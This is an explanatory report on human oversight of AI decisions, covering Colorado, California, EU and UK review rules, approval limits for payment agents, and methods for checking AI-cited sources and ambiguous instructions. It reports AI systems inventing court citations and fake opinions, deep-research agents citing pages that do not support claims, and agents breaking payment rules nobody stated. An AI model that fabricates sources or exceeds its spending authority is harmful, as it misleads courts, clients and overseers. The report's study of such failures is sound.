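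On 19 November 2026, Colorado's Department of Law adopted more detailed rules. National Law Review's *Colorado Adopts AI Rules Covering Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026) reports that whether a review is commercially reasonable depends on factors such as the possible harm to the consumer, the cost of review, technical feasibility and the availability of qualified staff. A company that declines to review must support its decision with specific evidence. The first two factors correspond to the loss and the review cost in the cost rule, so a company could offer its own calculation as part of that evidence, provided it includes the consumer's loss as well as the company's.

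The rules are not yet final, and nobody can enforce the act for now. Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026), dated 27 November, explains that the rules become final 20 days after publication, and that they can't be published until the state's Attorney General gives a formal opinion. The AI company xAI is challenging the act in court. A court order bars the Attorney General, who alone can enforce the act, from doing so until 14 days after the judge rules on xAI's motion.

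California's regulations on automated decisions, made under its consumer privacy law, also impose duties that begin on 1 January 2027. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) compares them with Colorado's. California's apply only if a business uses a system's output to make a significant decision without human involvement. They also exempt businesses below all three of the privacy law's size thresholds, one of which is about $28 million in annual revenue, while Colorado has no size limit. A covered business must generally let people opt out of the automated process or appeal to a person who can overturn the result. California employers also have to check the state's September 2026 law on dismissals by AI alone.

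The same review can therefore have different legal results. Suppose a trained loan officer considers the whole file, sees the AI's score and can depart from it. This involvement takes the officer's decision outside the rules on automated decisions in the EU, the UK and California, but it may not in Colorado. Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *Colorado's Updated AI Law* (2026) points out that the act has no general exemption for human-reviewed decisions, because the score can still affect what the reviewer decides. A company that operates in all four places can't rely on one statement that "a human makes the final decision".

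### What makes a person's involvement meaningful

Each of these legal systems distinguishes real human involvement from a formality, and their tests largely agree. EU authorities wrote in 2017 that involvement must be more than a "token review". For the UK, Browne Jacobson's *Algorithms in the hiring room* says a person must be able to influence the outcome before it takes effect, with the authority and competence to change it. California requires the reviewer to know how to interpret the output, analyse it together with other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision.

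Colorado's definition is the most detailed. It applies to the review a person can request after an adverse outcome. The reviewer must be trained for the task, have the authority to approve, change or override the decision, and consider the relevant primary evidence rather than simply defer to the output. They also need enough information to understand the system's purpose, its weaknesses and the main factors that produced the result.

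Sterz and colleagues say reviewers also need to be attentive, which is harder to require by law than authority or training. A record of how long a loan officer spent on a file and which documents they opened is better evidence of real involvement than a job description that gives them the power to say no.

The ICO found that employers often misjudge how far their recruitment decisions are automated. It spoke with 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026, according to Chambers' *What does the ICO’s warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment*. Most of them described their tools as support for human decisions, according to DLA Piper's *UK ICO report on automated decision-making in recruitment* (2026). However, the ICO's *Recruitment rewired* concludes that many employers who automate recruitment are probably making solely automated decisions with legal or similarly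 significant effects, and that they have fewer safeguards than the law requires.

Blake Morgan's *When the computer says no* reports that human involvement was especially thin in shortlisting. Suppose 300 people apply for a job, an AI system ranks them, and a recruiter carefully reads the top 20 applications. The recruiter has made a real decision about those 20, but the other 280 have lost their chance of the job because of a ranking that nobody checked. An employer that looks only at how it chose the successful candidate would conclude that a person made the decision.

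Thirty employers are too few to show how common the problem is across the UK, and the ICO's wording, "many" and "likely", is suitably cautious. But the finding casts doubt on surveys in which organisations describe their own oversight. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), a draft assessment of the new guidance's likely impact, cites one such survey of organisations that use AI, in which 84% said they check automated outputs, 67% reported significant checking and only 2% reported no oversight. The employers in the recruitment study might well have given the same answers.

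### Colorado's presumption that a score had influence

Colorado's new rules put the burden of proof on the organisation. Under the adopted text of Rule 6.2, quoted in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026), the state presumes that a rank, score, classification or recommendation about a person materially influenced the decision if the organisation reviewed it "before or during the decision-making process". So if a recruiter saw a candidate's score before deciding, the organisation has to show that the score didn't materially influence the decision.

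In the rules' hiring example, a manager reviews work samples, interviews every candidate and also looks at each candidate's AI score. The presumption applies because the manager saw the score, but the employer can probably rebut it with evidence of the manager's own review. If the manager just hires the candidate with the highest score, the employer has no such evidence to rebut it with.

To rebut the presumption, an employer can show that the person deciding:

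- independently reviewed substantial information other than the AI output
- had the time reasonably needed to do so
- had the authority and the expertise to carry out their own review

Evidence that the employer has made a decision inconsistent with the output also helps. This evidence needs care, because a good reviewer has few reasons to disagree with an accurate system. Setting managers a target for overrides would produce the evidence, but it would also push them to reject correct outputs. The employer would do better to record each disagreement and the reason for it.

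The presumption determines only whether the act covers the tool, and therefore whether the duties to notify, explain and review apply. It doesn't establish that the employer discriminated against anyone or made a bad decision.

Under the wording Staney quotes, an employer could avoid this particular presumption by having the manager commit to a decision before seeing the score. This would also improve the review, because deciding first guards against automation bias. Deciding first wouldn't help if the tool had already removed most of the candidates. Barnes & Thornburg's *Colorado’s New AI Hiring Law Creates Significant Compliance Considerations For Employers* (2026) explains that a tool can also materially influence a decision by filtering or narrowing what the manager considers.

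The presumption fits lending less well. AFSA (2026), a trade body for US consumer lenders, objected to part of the draft rules in the Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026). AFSA pointed out that credit applications are often decided by a documented rule, such as automatic refusal after a bankruptcy, rather than by a person's analysis of the case. If the rule would have led to a refusal whatever the score, the score had no influence, even though no person reviewed the file. That is a fair objection to a test based only on whether a person reviewed the case. But it doesn't show that the refusal was right, since the German bank's severance case also resulted from a fixed rule.

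### Review before a decision and review on request

A person can check a decision before it takes effect or reconsider it afterwards if someone asks. Colorado and the UK rely heavily on the second approach, which costs far less but leaves most errors uncorrected.

Suppose 300 of the invented lender's 1,000 weekly decisions are refusals, and 20 of its 30 errors are wrong refusals. The other ten errors are approvals of loans that customers can't afford. If one in five refused applicants asks for a review, the lender has to carry out 60 reviews instead of 1,000, and those 60 contain about four of the wrong refusals. Even if a reviewer corrects all four, 26 errors remain, including all ten wrong approvals, because hardly anyone asks a lender to reconsider a loan it has granted. A reviewer who checked every decision in advance and caught 60% of the errors would correct 18.

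Review before a decision also protects people who don't know they can complain, or who lack the time or confidence to do so. It is the only kind of review that can prevent irreversible harm. Under Colorado's rules, as Staney reports them, an organisation has up to 30 days to send its explanation and must finish a requested review within 45 days. A wrongly dismissed employee could therefore go without wages for 75 days, plus the time it takes to request the review. A wrongly rejected mortgage applicant might be approved only after someone else has bought the house.

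One important advantage of review on request is that the person affected can add information the original file lacks. The man with the severance payment, for example, could send the agreement itself. Under Colorado's rules, AI also "may not assist" in a requested review, so the second decision should be less likely to repeat the first one's mistake.

The two kinds of review therefore catch different errors, and serious decisions usually need both. For the three cases, a reasonable policy would be:

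The system decides £30 refunds on its own. Staff check a small sample of its decisions, including refusals, and customers can easily reach a person. Most organisations would lose more by checking every refund of this size than they could save.

For loan decisions, a person checks borderline applications before the lender issues a decision, along with refusals decided by one disputed fact, such as the applicant's income. Anyone refused gets an explanation that includes the deciding fact and can have a person with authority reconsider the case. The lender also reviews a sample of the refusals that nobody contests. In the EU, the lender must either meaningfully involve a person in every refusal or show that an exception applies.

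Before deciding whether to dismiss an employee, a manager examines the underlying evidence and hears from the employee, ideally without having seen the AI's recommendation. A different person hears any appeal. This is worth doing even in countries where the law allows less, because the loss is large, the employee bears most of it and a later correction can't fully repair it.

An organisation should also sort the steps that lead up to a decision by their consequences. An AI system that suspends a delivery driver's account "pending investigation" may leave the driver without income immediately, even if a person reverses the suspension two weeks later. If the suspension itself causes most of the harm, a person needs to review the case before the system suspends the account.

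### Value limits and two-person approval

Payments are easier to sort than dismissals because the possible loss is often close to the amount paid. Many organisations therefore set limits by value. The system pays small amounts by itself, one person approves larger ones, and two people approve the largest.

The cost rule can suggest where to set the limits. Suppose one payment in 1,000 would go to the wrong account and the company would never get the money back. An approver catches 60% of these payments. Each approval costs £5, and the approver wrongly holds up 1% of the correct payments, which costs £20 each time. Approval then saves more than it costs on payments above about £8,700.

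A second approver adds less, because the first has already stopped most of the wrong payments. If the second catches 60% of the remainder, a second approval is worthwhile for payments above about £21,400. If both people look at the same invoice on the same screen, the second might catch only 20% of what the first missed, and the threshold rises to about £64,000. A company can make better use of the second person by giving them a different check, such as phoning the supplier on a number already on file to confirm the new bank details.

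Two-person approval also guards against dishonesty, which this calculation leaves out. An employee who can both create a supplier and approve its invoices can steal from the company without an accomplice. Separating the two tasks can be worth the cost even for payments well below £21,400, since someone who means to steal will keep each payment under the limit.

An AI agent can carry out tasks such as ordering and paying without a person directing each step. The size of a single payment is a poor guide to whether the agent should need approval. With a limit of £500 per payment, it could make 200 payments of £400 and spend £80,000 without anyone's approval. It could do this by mistake, for example by misunderstanding an order and repeating it. A company therefore also needs limits on the total per day and per recipient, and approval for the first payment to any new account, whatever its size.

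Approval limits of this kind are consistent with the ICO's current expectations for agents, which it set out on 8 October 2026 when it asked organisations for evidence. Legal 500's *AI Agents And UK Data Protection Law* (2026) summarises them. The ICO expects organisations to choose deliberately how much autonomy an agent has, and to set permissions and approval thresholds in proportion to the risk. The emerging practices it cites include requiring human approval for high-risk actions and giving an agent only the access it needs. These expectations cover agents' use of personal data, so they set no limits in pounds, but the same controls are suitable for financial decisions.

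Payment controls have to work even if the agent is mistaken. Spending limits should be set on the bank account or payment card, because a limit that appears only in the agent's instructions depends on the agent following them. The approver needs to see the original invoice and the recipient's account details, because a summary written by the agent may repeat its mistake. A second AI agent shouldn't count as the second approver, because it can share the first agent's errors and can't be held responsible for the payment.

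### Accountability when people can't check every action

Approval limits work only while people can keep up with the requests. A finance manager who gets five requests a day from an agent will probably consider each one carefully, but at 500 a day the manager has less than a minute for each, and approval becomes the kind of formality that regulators already reject. In fast financial processes, such as screening card payments for fraud, requiring a person to approve each action would defeat the purpose of the system.

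The ICO's impact assessment cites a 2024 Bank of England survey of UK financial firms, which found that 75% used AI and that 55% of their AI applications involved some automated decision-making. Of these automated uses, only 2% were fully autonomous, and the firms rated 62% as low importance. The survey is two years old, and it can't show whether the people involved in the other 98% did more than approve what the system proposed.

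The usual argument for keeping a person "in the loop" instead of relying on technical controls, even if that person seems to offer little protection, is that somebody must remain accountable. Regulators insist on this. The ICO's technology director said that an agent's autonomy "is not an excuse for poor compliance", and the ICO's advertising report states that an organisation can't transfer its responsibility by handing the work to an AI agent.

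Both positions are right because accountability and review are different jobs. A reviewer judges one output, while an accountable person decides what the system may do, how much it may spend and when it must stop, and answers for the results. The ICO similarly proposes that organisations register each agent to an owner, with a set purpose and permissions. Hunton's *UK ICO Publishes Report on Data Protection Expectations for AI-Enabled Online Advertising* (2026) adds that, in the ICO's view, meaningful oversight requires the organisation to understand the system's objectives, the data and actions available to it, and the points at which a person can intervene, not just look at results afterwards.

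Naming an owner doesn't catch errors. If the owner of a payment agent can't lower its limits or switch it off, naming them only settles who will be blamed for its errors. An owner with those powers can reduce the damage from errors that no reviewer will see in time, for example by cutting the agent's daily limit from £80,000 to £5,000 until staff have checked a sample of its payments.

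## Checking outputs that rest on unknown or unreliable data

An approver can compare a payment summary with the original invoice. Many AI outputs come with nothing so convenient. A memo may give a growth rate without a source, or cite a report that nobody in the organisation has opened. The reviewer then needs the claim's provenance, the record of where it came from and how it changed on the way. The data behind an output can be at fault in four ways, and each calls for a different check:

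| Problem | How it shows | What the reviewer can do |
|---|---|---|
| The source is unknown | There is no citation, or the citation leads to nothing | Search for the original, and drop the claim if nobody can find it |
| The source is known but poor | Its figures are impossible, or a later ruling has overturned it | Check the source by itself and look for a better one |
| The source is good but doesn't support the claim | The link works and the topic fits, but the passage says something else | Read the cited passage |
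| The input differs from the system's training data | Often there is no sign, and the output looks normal | Compare the input with the training data, and test the system on similar cases with known answers |

A reviewer who checks only that a cited report is real and reliable will approve a memo that cites it for a figure the report doesn't contain.

### Invented sources in court filings

Court filings provide the best public record of what happens when nobody looks up a source, because the other side has a reason to check and judges publish what they find. *AI Hallucination Cases* (Charlotin) lists decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI. The list had reached 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). Not all ended in sanctions. Most involve people representing themselves,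 but more than 800 involve licensed lawyers (Hicks, 2026, *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*).

New cases fell from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third. Charlotin told Robert that better models and tools explain most of the decline and that he doesn't think there are many cases, all things considered.

Asking an AI system for the source of its own claim can produce another invention. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 New York case, two lawyers cited at least six decisions that ChatGPT had made up. When the other side and the court challenged them, they filed copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written. The judge fined them and their firm $5,000.

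Repeated AI review didn't prevent false citations in a trademark case described in The National Law Review's *From Hallucination to Sanctions* (2026). A lawyer put his brief through three rounds of AI review but never checked the citations himself, and 14 of the 60 cases in it didn't exist. He filed more false citations after the court questioned the first ones. In February 2026 the judge entered a default judgment because of his conduct, so his client lost the case. In October the court ordered the lawyer to pay $38,877.59 in fees and costs.

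Human review can fail if nobody is assigned to open the sources. Mondaq's *Sanctions For Misuse Of AI In Court Submissions Increasing Sharply* describes an Illinois case in which a partner drafted text with ChatGPT, knowing that other partners would review it. They did review it, but the lead lawyer didn't regard checking the cases as part of his final review. He later argued that only one of the brief's 58 cited cases was false. The other side then found 14 places where a cited case didn't support the point it was cited for. The court fined the firm $50,000 and the partner $10,000. One invented source is a good reason to check all the others, because it shows that whoever prepared the document wasn't opening them.

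Fixing the errors a reviewer happens to find isn't enough either. A Louisiana lawyer's clerk caught invented quotations in a draft, according to The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026). The lawyer asked Claude to correct them and filed the result without reading it. The judge found seven quotations that were missing from the original rulings or misrepresented.

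A lookup tool can catch cases that don't exist. The one Hicks describes, from the US non-profit Free Law Project, matches citations against more than 18 million in its database, but it can't check whether a case supports the point it's cited for. In an analysis of 3,609 errors reported in Legal Reader's *AI "Hallucinations" Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* (2026), 53% were invented cases, 26% were misdescriptions of real ones and 20% were false quotations. If those proportions are roughly right, a reviewer who only confirms that each case exists will miss nearly half the errors.

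The distinction also affects what the reviewer should do next. *Court Finds AI Hallucinations in Filing by Former State Senate Candidate* (The Volokh Conspiracy, 2026) reports an April 2026 New York decision in which the judge distinguished between invented cases, real cases cited with a wrong page number, and real cases whose rulings the lawyer had misdescribed. A wrong page number needs a correction, while a misdescribed ruling may invalidate the argument that depends on it. The lawyer had sworn that she checked citations by hand, which the judge found obviously false. Because a signed statement that they checked proves little, an organisation should ask reviewers for a link to the passage they read.

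Specialist tools that search a legal database before answering reduce the problem but don't remove it. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article by Magesh and colleagues that found error rates of 17% to 33% in such tools.

### Using a model to check references

One way to save labour is to have a second model check the first one's references. In *GHOSTCITE*, Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026) tested how well 13 models could do this. They first asked each model to list papers in 40 fields of computer science and looked up the results. They then gave each model 100 references from published papers, half of them valid, and asked it to judge whether each was valid, with online search switched on.

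| Model | Released | Invented references | Correct verdicts out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 | August 2025 | 14% | 35 |
| GLM-4.5 | July 2025 | 21% | 33 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | May 2025 | 22% | 27 |
| Qwen3-Max | September 2025 | 24% | 34 |
| Kimi K2 | September 2025 | 42% | 40 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | April 2025 | 46% | 35 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 51% | 36 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | June 2025 | 59% | 32 |
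| ERNIE 4.5 | June 2025 | 72% | 56 |
| UI-TARS 1.5 | April 2025 | 79% | 47 |
| Grok 4 Fast | September 2025 | 80% | 32 |
| Phi-4 | December 2024 | 87% | 41 |
| Hunyuan A13B | June 2025 | 95% | 48 |

The average was 38 correct verdicts out of 100, when tossing a coin would give about 50. Only ERNIE 4.5 did better than chance, by rejecting nearly everything. It rejected all 50 invalid references but also 44 of the 50 valid ones.

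On average, the models caught 46% of the invalid references and rejected 70% of the valid ones. If both mistakes are equally harmful, such a checker does more good than harm only when over 60% of the references it sees are invalid. The exact scores need some caution, though, because something other than ignorance must have affected them. A model that merely didn't know the answers should score about 50, but reversing Claude Sonnet 4's verdicts would have made 73 of them correct.

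These models are also old. UA.News' *New AI models have almost stopped inventing academic references*, a report on an article in *Nature*, describes a test of 20 models released between mid-2024 and late 2026, in which the newest almost never cited papers that didn't exist. The analysis appeared in a blog post and wasn't peer reviewed. But it is consistent with the fall in court cases, and an organisation that uses a current model should expect far fewer invented references than the table shows. The analysis also found that models' preference for their own texts over others' has grown, which is a reason not to let a model check its own work.

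Looking up a citation in a database is a safer first check than asking a model whether it's real, but a failed lookup doesn't prove the citation was invented. When Xu and colleagues ran 2.2 million citations from published papers through their own lookup software, it flagged 2,530. Sixteen research assistants spent about a month checking those and found that 51% were valid, 19% were websites or other non-academic sources, and only 29% were invalid. One of the flagged papers had been published under a much longer title.

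A reviewer can also mistake a nonexistent article for a real one. One reference had an entry in Google Scholar because several papers had cited it, but the journal had never published such an article. The reviewer has to find the document itself, since an index entry may only show that other people cited it without checking that it existed.

### Poor sources that look rigorous

A real source can still be unreliable, and even peer-reviewed papers now cite work that doesn't exist, although rarely. The Decoder's *AI-hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines, researchers warn* reports that an audit found 4,046 invented references among 97.1 million in biomedical papers, or about one in 24,000. In CBS News' *AI is fabricating citations in biomedical studies, researchers find*, the audit's lead author says an AI app put an invented reference into one of his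 own papers, which passed several layers of peer review before an editor noticed it. If a decision depends heavily on one paper, the reviewer may need to check that paper's sources as well.

Impossible statistics are harder to notice because they make a source look careful. Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, tested whether six models could spot them: Claude Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, Qwen 32B, OLMo 3.1 Think and GPT-5.4. Each trial used a workplace message thread in which four sources estimated the same quantity. The quantity was a company's customer retention, the return on its advertising or the prevalence of a disease. The experimenters varied whether one source gave only a number, also described a plausible method, or added statistics to that description. The statistics were either valid or ones that the method couldn't have produced.

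In the retention scenario, the impossible statistic was a 95% confidence interval only 0.06 percentage points wide, from a sample of 2,400 customers. The interval shows how far chance in the sampling could have moved the result. For a share p in a sample of n, it extends about 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n) on either side of p. With 75% retention, that is about 1.7 points on either side, so the interval should have been about 3.5 points wide, nearly 60 times the reported width.

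When Pradhan and Goley showed the claim alone and asked for a statistical review, the models identified this flaw in 95% to 100% of cases. They did worse in the other scenarios. Five models identified the flaw in the disease figures at least 75% of the time, but GPT-5.4 did so only 20% of the time, and no model exceeded 23% on the advertising figures. All six also criticised every valid claim. A model's criticism of a statistic is therefore useful only if it identifies a specific flaw the reviewer can confirm.

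The models did much worse when the same claim appeared alongside the other three sources. When asked which source they would rely on most, they chose the one with impossible statistics 76% to 100% of the time, even though the other three disagreed with it. They chose it only 7% to 36% of the time when it gave just a number.

Much of this trust came from the description of the method, which was sound. When given the method without statistics, the models chose the source 62% to 98% of the time. Adding impossible statistics raised that rate for four models and lowered it for Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 (from 97% to 84% for Opus 4.5). But the models' own numerical estimates also moved towards the source, and impossible statistics had about 74% of the extra effect that valid ones had. Sonnet 4.5 questioned the retention interval in 29% of its written reasoning, more often than any other model whose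 reasoning was available, but still endorsed the source in about half of those cases.

Telling the models to think critically made no real difference. A checklist that named the exact flaws to look for lowered three models' trust in the impossible statistics, but also in valid ones. Pradhan and Goley conclude that it produced general suspicion. That seems overstated for GPT-5.4, whose reliance on the source fell by 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1 when the statistics were impossible and by 0.04 when they were valid. For the other three models, the checklist did little or increased trust. In practice, nobody could write such a checklist without already knowing what was wrong.

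A reviewer can use this result by taking the important figures out of a memo and checking them one at a time, without the argument they support. A second model that reads the whole memo may well repeat the first model's mistake.

### Citations that lead to the right page but don't support the claim

Deep research agents are AI systems that run many web searches and write a report with citations. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, tested 14 models as agents of this kind on 130 research questions. For each citation they measured separately whether the link worked, whether the page was on the right topic, and whether it supported the facts in the claim. These are the results for seven of the models:

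| Model | Link works | Page is relevant | Page supports the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.2% | 83.9% | 54.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |

Of the others, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6, Codex and Gemini 3 Flash had support rates between 45% and 59%. The three open models (OSS-120B, Llama 4 Maverick and Pixtral Large) often failed to produce a cited report.

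At the measured rates, a GPT-5.4 report with 40 cited claims would have no broken links, two or three links to off-topic pages and about 21 unsupported claims. A reviewer who opens each link and glances at the page would catch the off-topic pages but miss about 18 other unsupported claims.

Some of the unsupported claims are probably true and have a good source elsewhere, but the reviewer can't rely on them until somebody finds it. An AI judge made these assessments, after people had reviewed 50 to 100 of its judgments. It failed a claim if the cited page contradicted it, didn't mention it or left the matter uncertain. It also treated a citation at the end of a passage as covering all the uncited sentences before it, which is a stricter reading than many human writers intend.

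Onweller and colleagues found that citations got worse when they raised the maximum number of search steps from two to 150. Support for the cited claims fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6, although the links still worked and the pages stayed on topic. A long list of sources is therefore no reason to check a report less closely, though readers tend to do so. Silvello (2026), in *Data Citation for Large Language Models*, cites research showing that people put too much trust in answers with citations, even when the citations are random.

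### Finding the passage that produced the answer

Checking whether a source supports an AI's answer takes longest when the source is long and the output doesn't include a reference to the relevant passage. In *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing*, Lin, Zeighami and Parameswaran (2026) give an example from a project they take part in on police use of force. Journalists want the names of the officers involved in each of more than 3,500 cases, and the example record is 35 pages long. To be sure of the AI's answer, the journalists often read the whole document.

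The model can point to the sentences it used, but those sentences may not contain the answer. Lin and colleagues therefore propose testing a passage by giving the same model only that passage and the original question. The passage counts as verifiable provenance only if the model gives the same answer as it did with the full text, or an equivalent one. The passage is minimal if removing any one sentence changes the answer.

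In one test, three models picked out the supporting sentences for 2,500 pairs of questions and documents. The chosen sentences reproduced the answer in 65% of cases for GPT-4o mini, 74% for GPT-4o and 53% for Gemini 2 Flash. These are old models, and newer ones may do better. Searching for the sentences closest in meaning to the question also often failed. Even when the search returned a tenth of the text, those sentences reproduced the answer in only 49% to 78% of cases, depending on the set of documents.

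When the passage fails the test, the reviewer has to read the full document. Suppose reading a 35-page record takes 35 minutes and reading a passage takes one. If 65% of passages are sufficient, the average is 0.65 × 1 + 0.35 × 36, or about 13 minutes per record. Reviewing 3,500 records would then take roughly 770 hours, compared with about 2,040 hours for reading everything and 58 hours if every passage were sufficient. Lin and colleagues' software searches for a passage that passes the test, at about the same cost as asking the original question.

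These savings depend on running the test before the reviewer starts. Otherwise the reviewer has to work out from the passage alone whether something is missing, and an incomplete passage can look convincing.

An answer can pass the test and still be wrong, because the test shows only that the passage was enough for the model to reach that answer. If the model mistakes a witness for the officer who used force, it may make the same mistake again when it sees only that paragraph. A short passage can also leave out an exception that appears twenty pages later. And the test is of little use for an answer such as "the contract contains no penalty clause", because a model might give the same answer for a blank page. Somebody still has to search the whole document to check answers like that.

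### Inputs unlike the training data

A system can also fail when its sources are accurate and it quotes them correctly, because its training data had few or no similar cases. The river-temperature classifier, for example, made far more errors at stations it hadn't been trained on, and its confidence scores gave little indication of this.

Xu and colleagues found a similar pattern in invented references. Of the papers that the models dated to 2000, 28% didn't exist, compared with 99% of those dated to 2025, presumably because the training data contained few papers that recent. The rate also varied by field, averaging 29% in language processing and 80% in digital libraries. Even DeepSeek V3.1, the best of the models, invented 2.6% of references in computer vision and 52.5% in a catch-all category for other computer science. A reviewer who relied on its overall rate of 14% would check too many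 references in computer vision and far too few in the catch-all category.

Reviewers need to know which period, places and types of case the training data covered, because rereading the output won't show them whether a case falls outside that range. The organisation should ask its supplier for this information in advance. For a case outside the range, the best evidence of whether the output is reliable is how the system performed on similar cases with known outcomes. If there are none, a person should make the decision without relying on the output.

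### Checking a lending memo

A reviewer rarely has time to trace every statement in a document, so the procedure begins by deciding which ones to trace:

1. List the claims that carry the decision, meaning those that would change it if they were false.
2. Trace each one to its source and open the original.
3. Read the passage and decide whether it supports the claim by itself. Then look for exceptions elsewhere in the document.
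4. Look for an independent source, meaning one that didn't get its information from the first.
5. Reject any claim that nobody can trace, or pass it to someone with the expertise to settle it.

Suppose an AI system drafts a memo in favour of lending £400,000 to a bakery wholesaler. Repayments would be £90,000 a year, and the bank requires a yearly cash profit of at least 1.25 times that amount, or £112,500. The memo makes six claims:

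- Revenue last year was £3.1 million, and 4% of it was cash profit, according to the company's accounts.
- The largest customer has a contract until 2029.
- A survey of 600 customers found that 92% reorder each year, with a 95% confidence interval of 91.97% to 92.03%.
- The market for bread grew by 6%, according to a trade report.
- A court ruling makes the director's personal guarantee enforceable.
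- The bank's scoring model puts the chance of default at 2%.

The reviewer can skip checking the market growth figure, because the bank would make the same decision if growth were 3%. The memo should either drop the figure or mark it as unchecked.

**Revenue.** The £3.1 million figure in the accounts is a forecast for next year. Last year's revenue was £2.6 million. At 4% of revenue, the cash profit falls from £124,000 to £104,000, below the bank's requirement. The company's bank statements also show about £2.6 million coming in. They are better confirmation than its tax return, which probably draws on the same books as the accounts.

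Under clause 4, the contract runs until 2029, and a model given only that clause would repeat the memo's claim. But clause 19 lets the customer leave with 90 days' notice, and the reviewer finds it only by looking for exceptions.

The survey of 600 customers should give an interval of about 2.2 points either side of 92%, more than 70 times as wide as the one in the memo. The reviewer asks for the original responses and ignores the claim until they arrive.

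The reviewer looks up the ruling's citation, then searches by the parties' names and the date, and finds no such case. The reviewer deletes the ruling and asks a solicitor about the guarantee, which may be enforceable without it.

According to the supplier, the training data for the default-scoring model covered shops and restaurants. The bank has made 40 earlier loans to wholesalers with scores of about 2%, and four defaulted. If the true default rate were 2% and the defaults were independent, four or more would occur less than 1% of the time. But a single cause, such as a jump in flour prices, might explain all four, so the reviewer sends the application to a risk analyst instead of replacing the 2% score with 10%.

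The revenue error alone is enough to reject the memo's recommendation, and a reviewer would find it by opening one document. A reviewer with only ten minutes should therefore start with the figure that most affects the decision. The wholesaler might still qualify for a smaller loan, so rejecting the memo doesn't settle the application.

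## Dealing with ambiguous requests and inputs

The reviewer of the bakery memo could settle most doubts by opening a document, but when an instruction is unclear, only the person who wrote it may know what it means. Suppose a facilities manager tells a company's payment agent, "Pay Harlow Cleaning £1,200 for March and April." The manager might mean £1,200 in total or £1,200 for each month, which would come to £2,400.

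An instruction like this can go wrong in three ways:

- **Ambiguity:** the request has several reasonable meanings, as this one does.
- **Missing facts:** the request leaves out something the system needs. "Pay Harlow Cleaning for March" gives no amount.
- **A clear request that the model can't answer:** "Pay Harlow Cleaning £1,200, less any tax we must withhold" has one meaning, but the model may not know the tax rule.

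These problems need different remedies. *From Answers to Interpretations* (Nahum, Nayman and colleagues, 2026) treats ambiguity as a reason to ask for clarification or hold back an answer, and a gap in the model's knowledge as a reason to hedge, use a tool or improve the model. The facilities manager can say which amount they meant and can probably supply a missing one. They are unlikely to know the tax rule, so that question should go to a tax specialist.

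Sending the proposed payment to a reviewer does little to resolve the ambiguity. The reviewer sees £1,200 in both the instruction and the payment screen, and approves it. Even a reviewer who notices both meanings has only the same sentence to go on. If the meanings are equally likely, the reviewer will pick the wrong one half the time, however long they look, so the catch rate in the cost rule stays low. The reviewer could phone the manager, but the agent could have asked the manager before preparing the payment. A reviewer helps if they have information the agent lacks, such as the cleaning contract.

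The same applies to ambiguous data, such as the income field that doesn't specify whose income it records. Somebody has to ask the applicant, and the lender should relabel the field to prevent the same ambiguity in later applications.

### What unclear instructions do to an agent's work

In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) measured the damage from ambiguous and missing information separately. They took 48 computer tasks with full instructions and rewrote each in six ways, making the goal, the context or the constraints either ambiguous or absent. In one task, for example, they replaced a request for a file's exact line count with a request for a suitable summary, or named the file without saying what to produce. Five models attempted every version, including the original, three times with each of four harnesses (the software that gives a model its tools and manages its work), for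 a total of 20,160 runs.

In one experiment, unclear goals cut the share of tasks that AI agents completed by 57 percentage points. Some of the agents that didn't finish had stopped to ask a question, which nobody answered. When the context was unclear, agents used about 66,600 more tokens (the units of text a model processes) per run but were no more successful. Unclear constraints reduced completion by only two points but compliance with the rules by 73. In all three cases, missing information lowered success more than ambiguous information did.

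The fall in compliance is less serious than it sounds, because some versions left out a rule and still penalized the agent for breaking it. But a company creates much the same situation if nobody tells its payment agent that new suppliers need approval. The agent pays a new supplier, the task looks finished, and nothing in the output shows that it broke a rule. Huang and colleagues estimate that answering the agents' questions would allow them to finish much of the incomplete work but wouldn't prevent most rule violations. An agent can't be relied on to ask about a rule nobody has mentioned, which is another reason to set payment limits on the bank account itself.

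### Models recognise ambiguity but rarely ask

In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) tested whether models that can recognise an ambiguous question also ask about it. They sampled 1,000 questions from AmbigQA, a public dataset: 575 ambiguous and 425 clear. "Who played Annie?", for example, is ambiguous because different actresses played her in the 1982, 1999 and 2014 versions. Ten models first answered the questions, with and without Wikipedia passages retrieved for each one, and then separately judged whether each question was ambiguous.

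The table shows how often each model called a question ambiguous without the passages, and how often it asked for clarification when answering an ambiguous one.

| Model | Ambiguous questions called ambiguous | Clear questions called ambiguous | Asked, without passages | Asked, with passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 80.3% | 61.9% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 75.5% | 51.8% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
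| Qwen2.5 14B | 69.7% | 68.2% | 1.9% | 1.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 68.7% | 61.6% | 4.9% | 2.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 68.0% | 63.3% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
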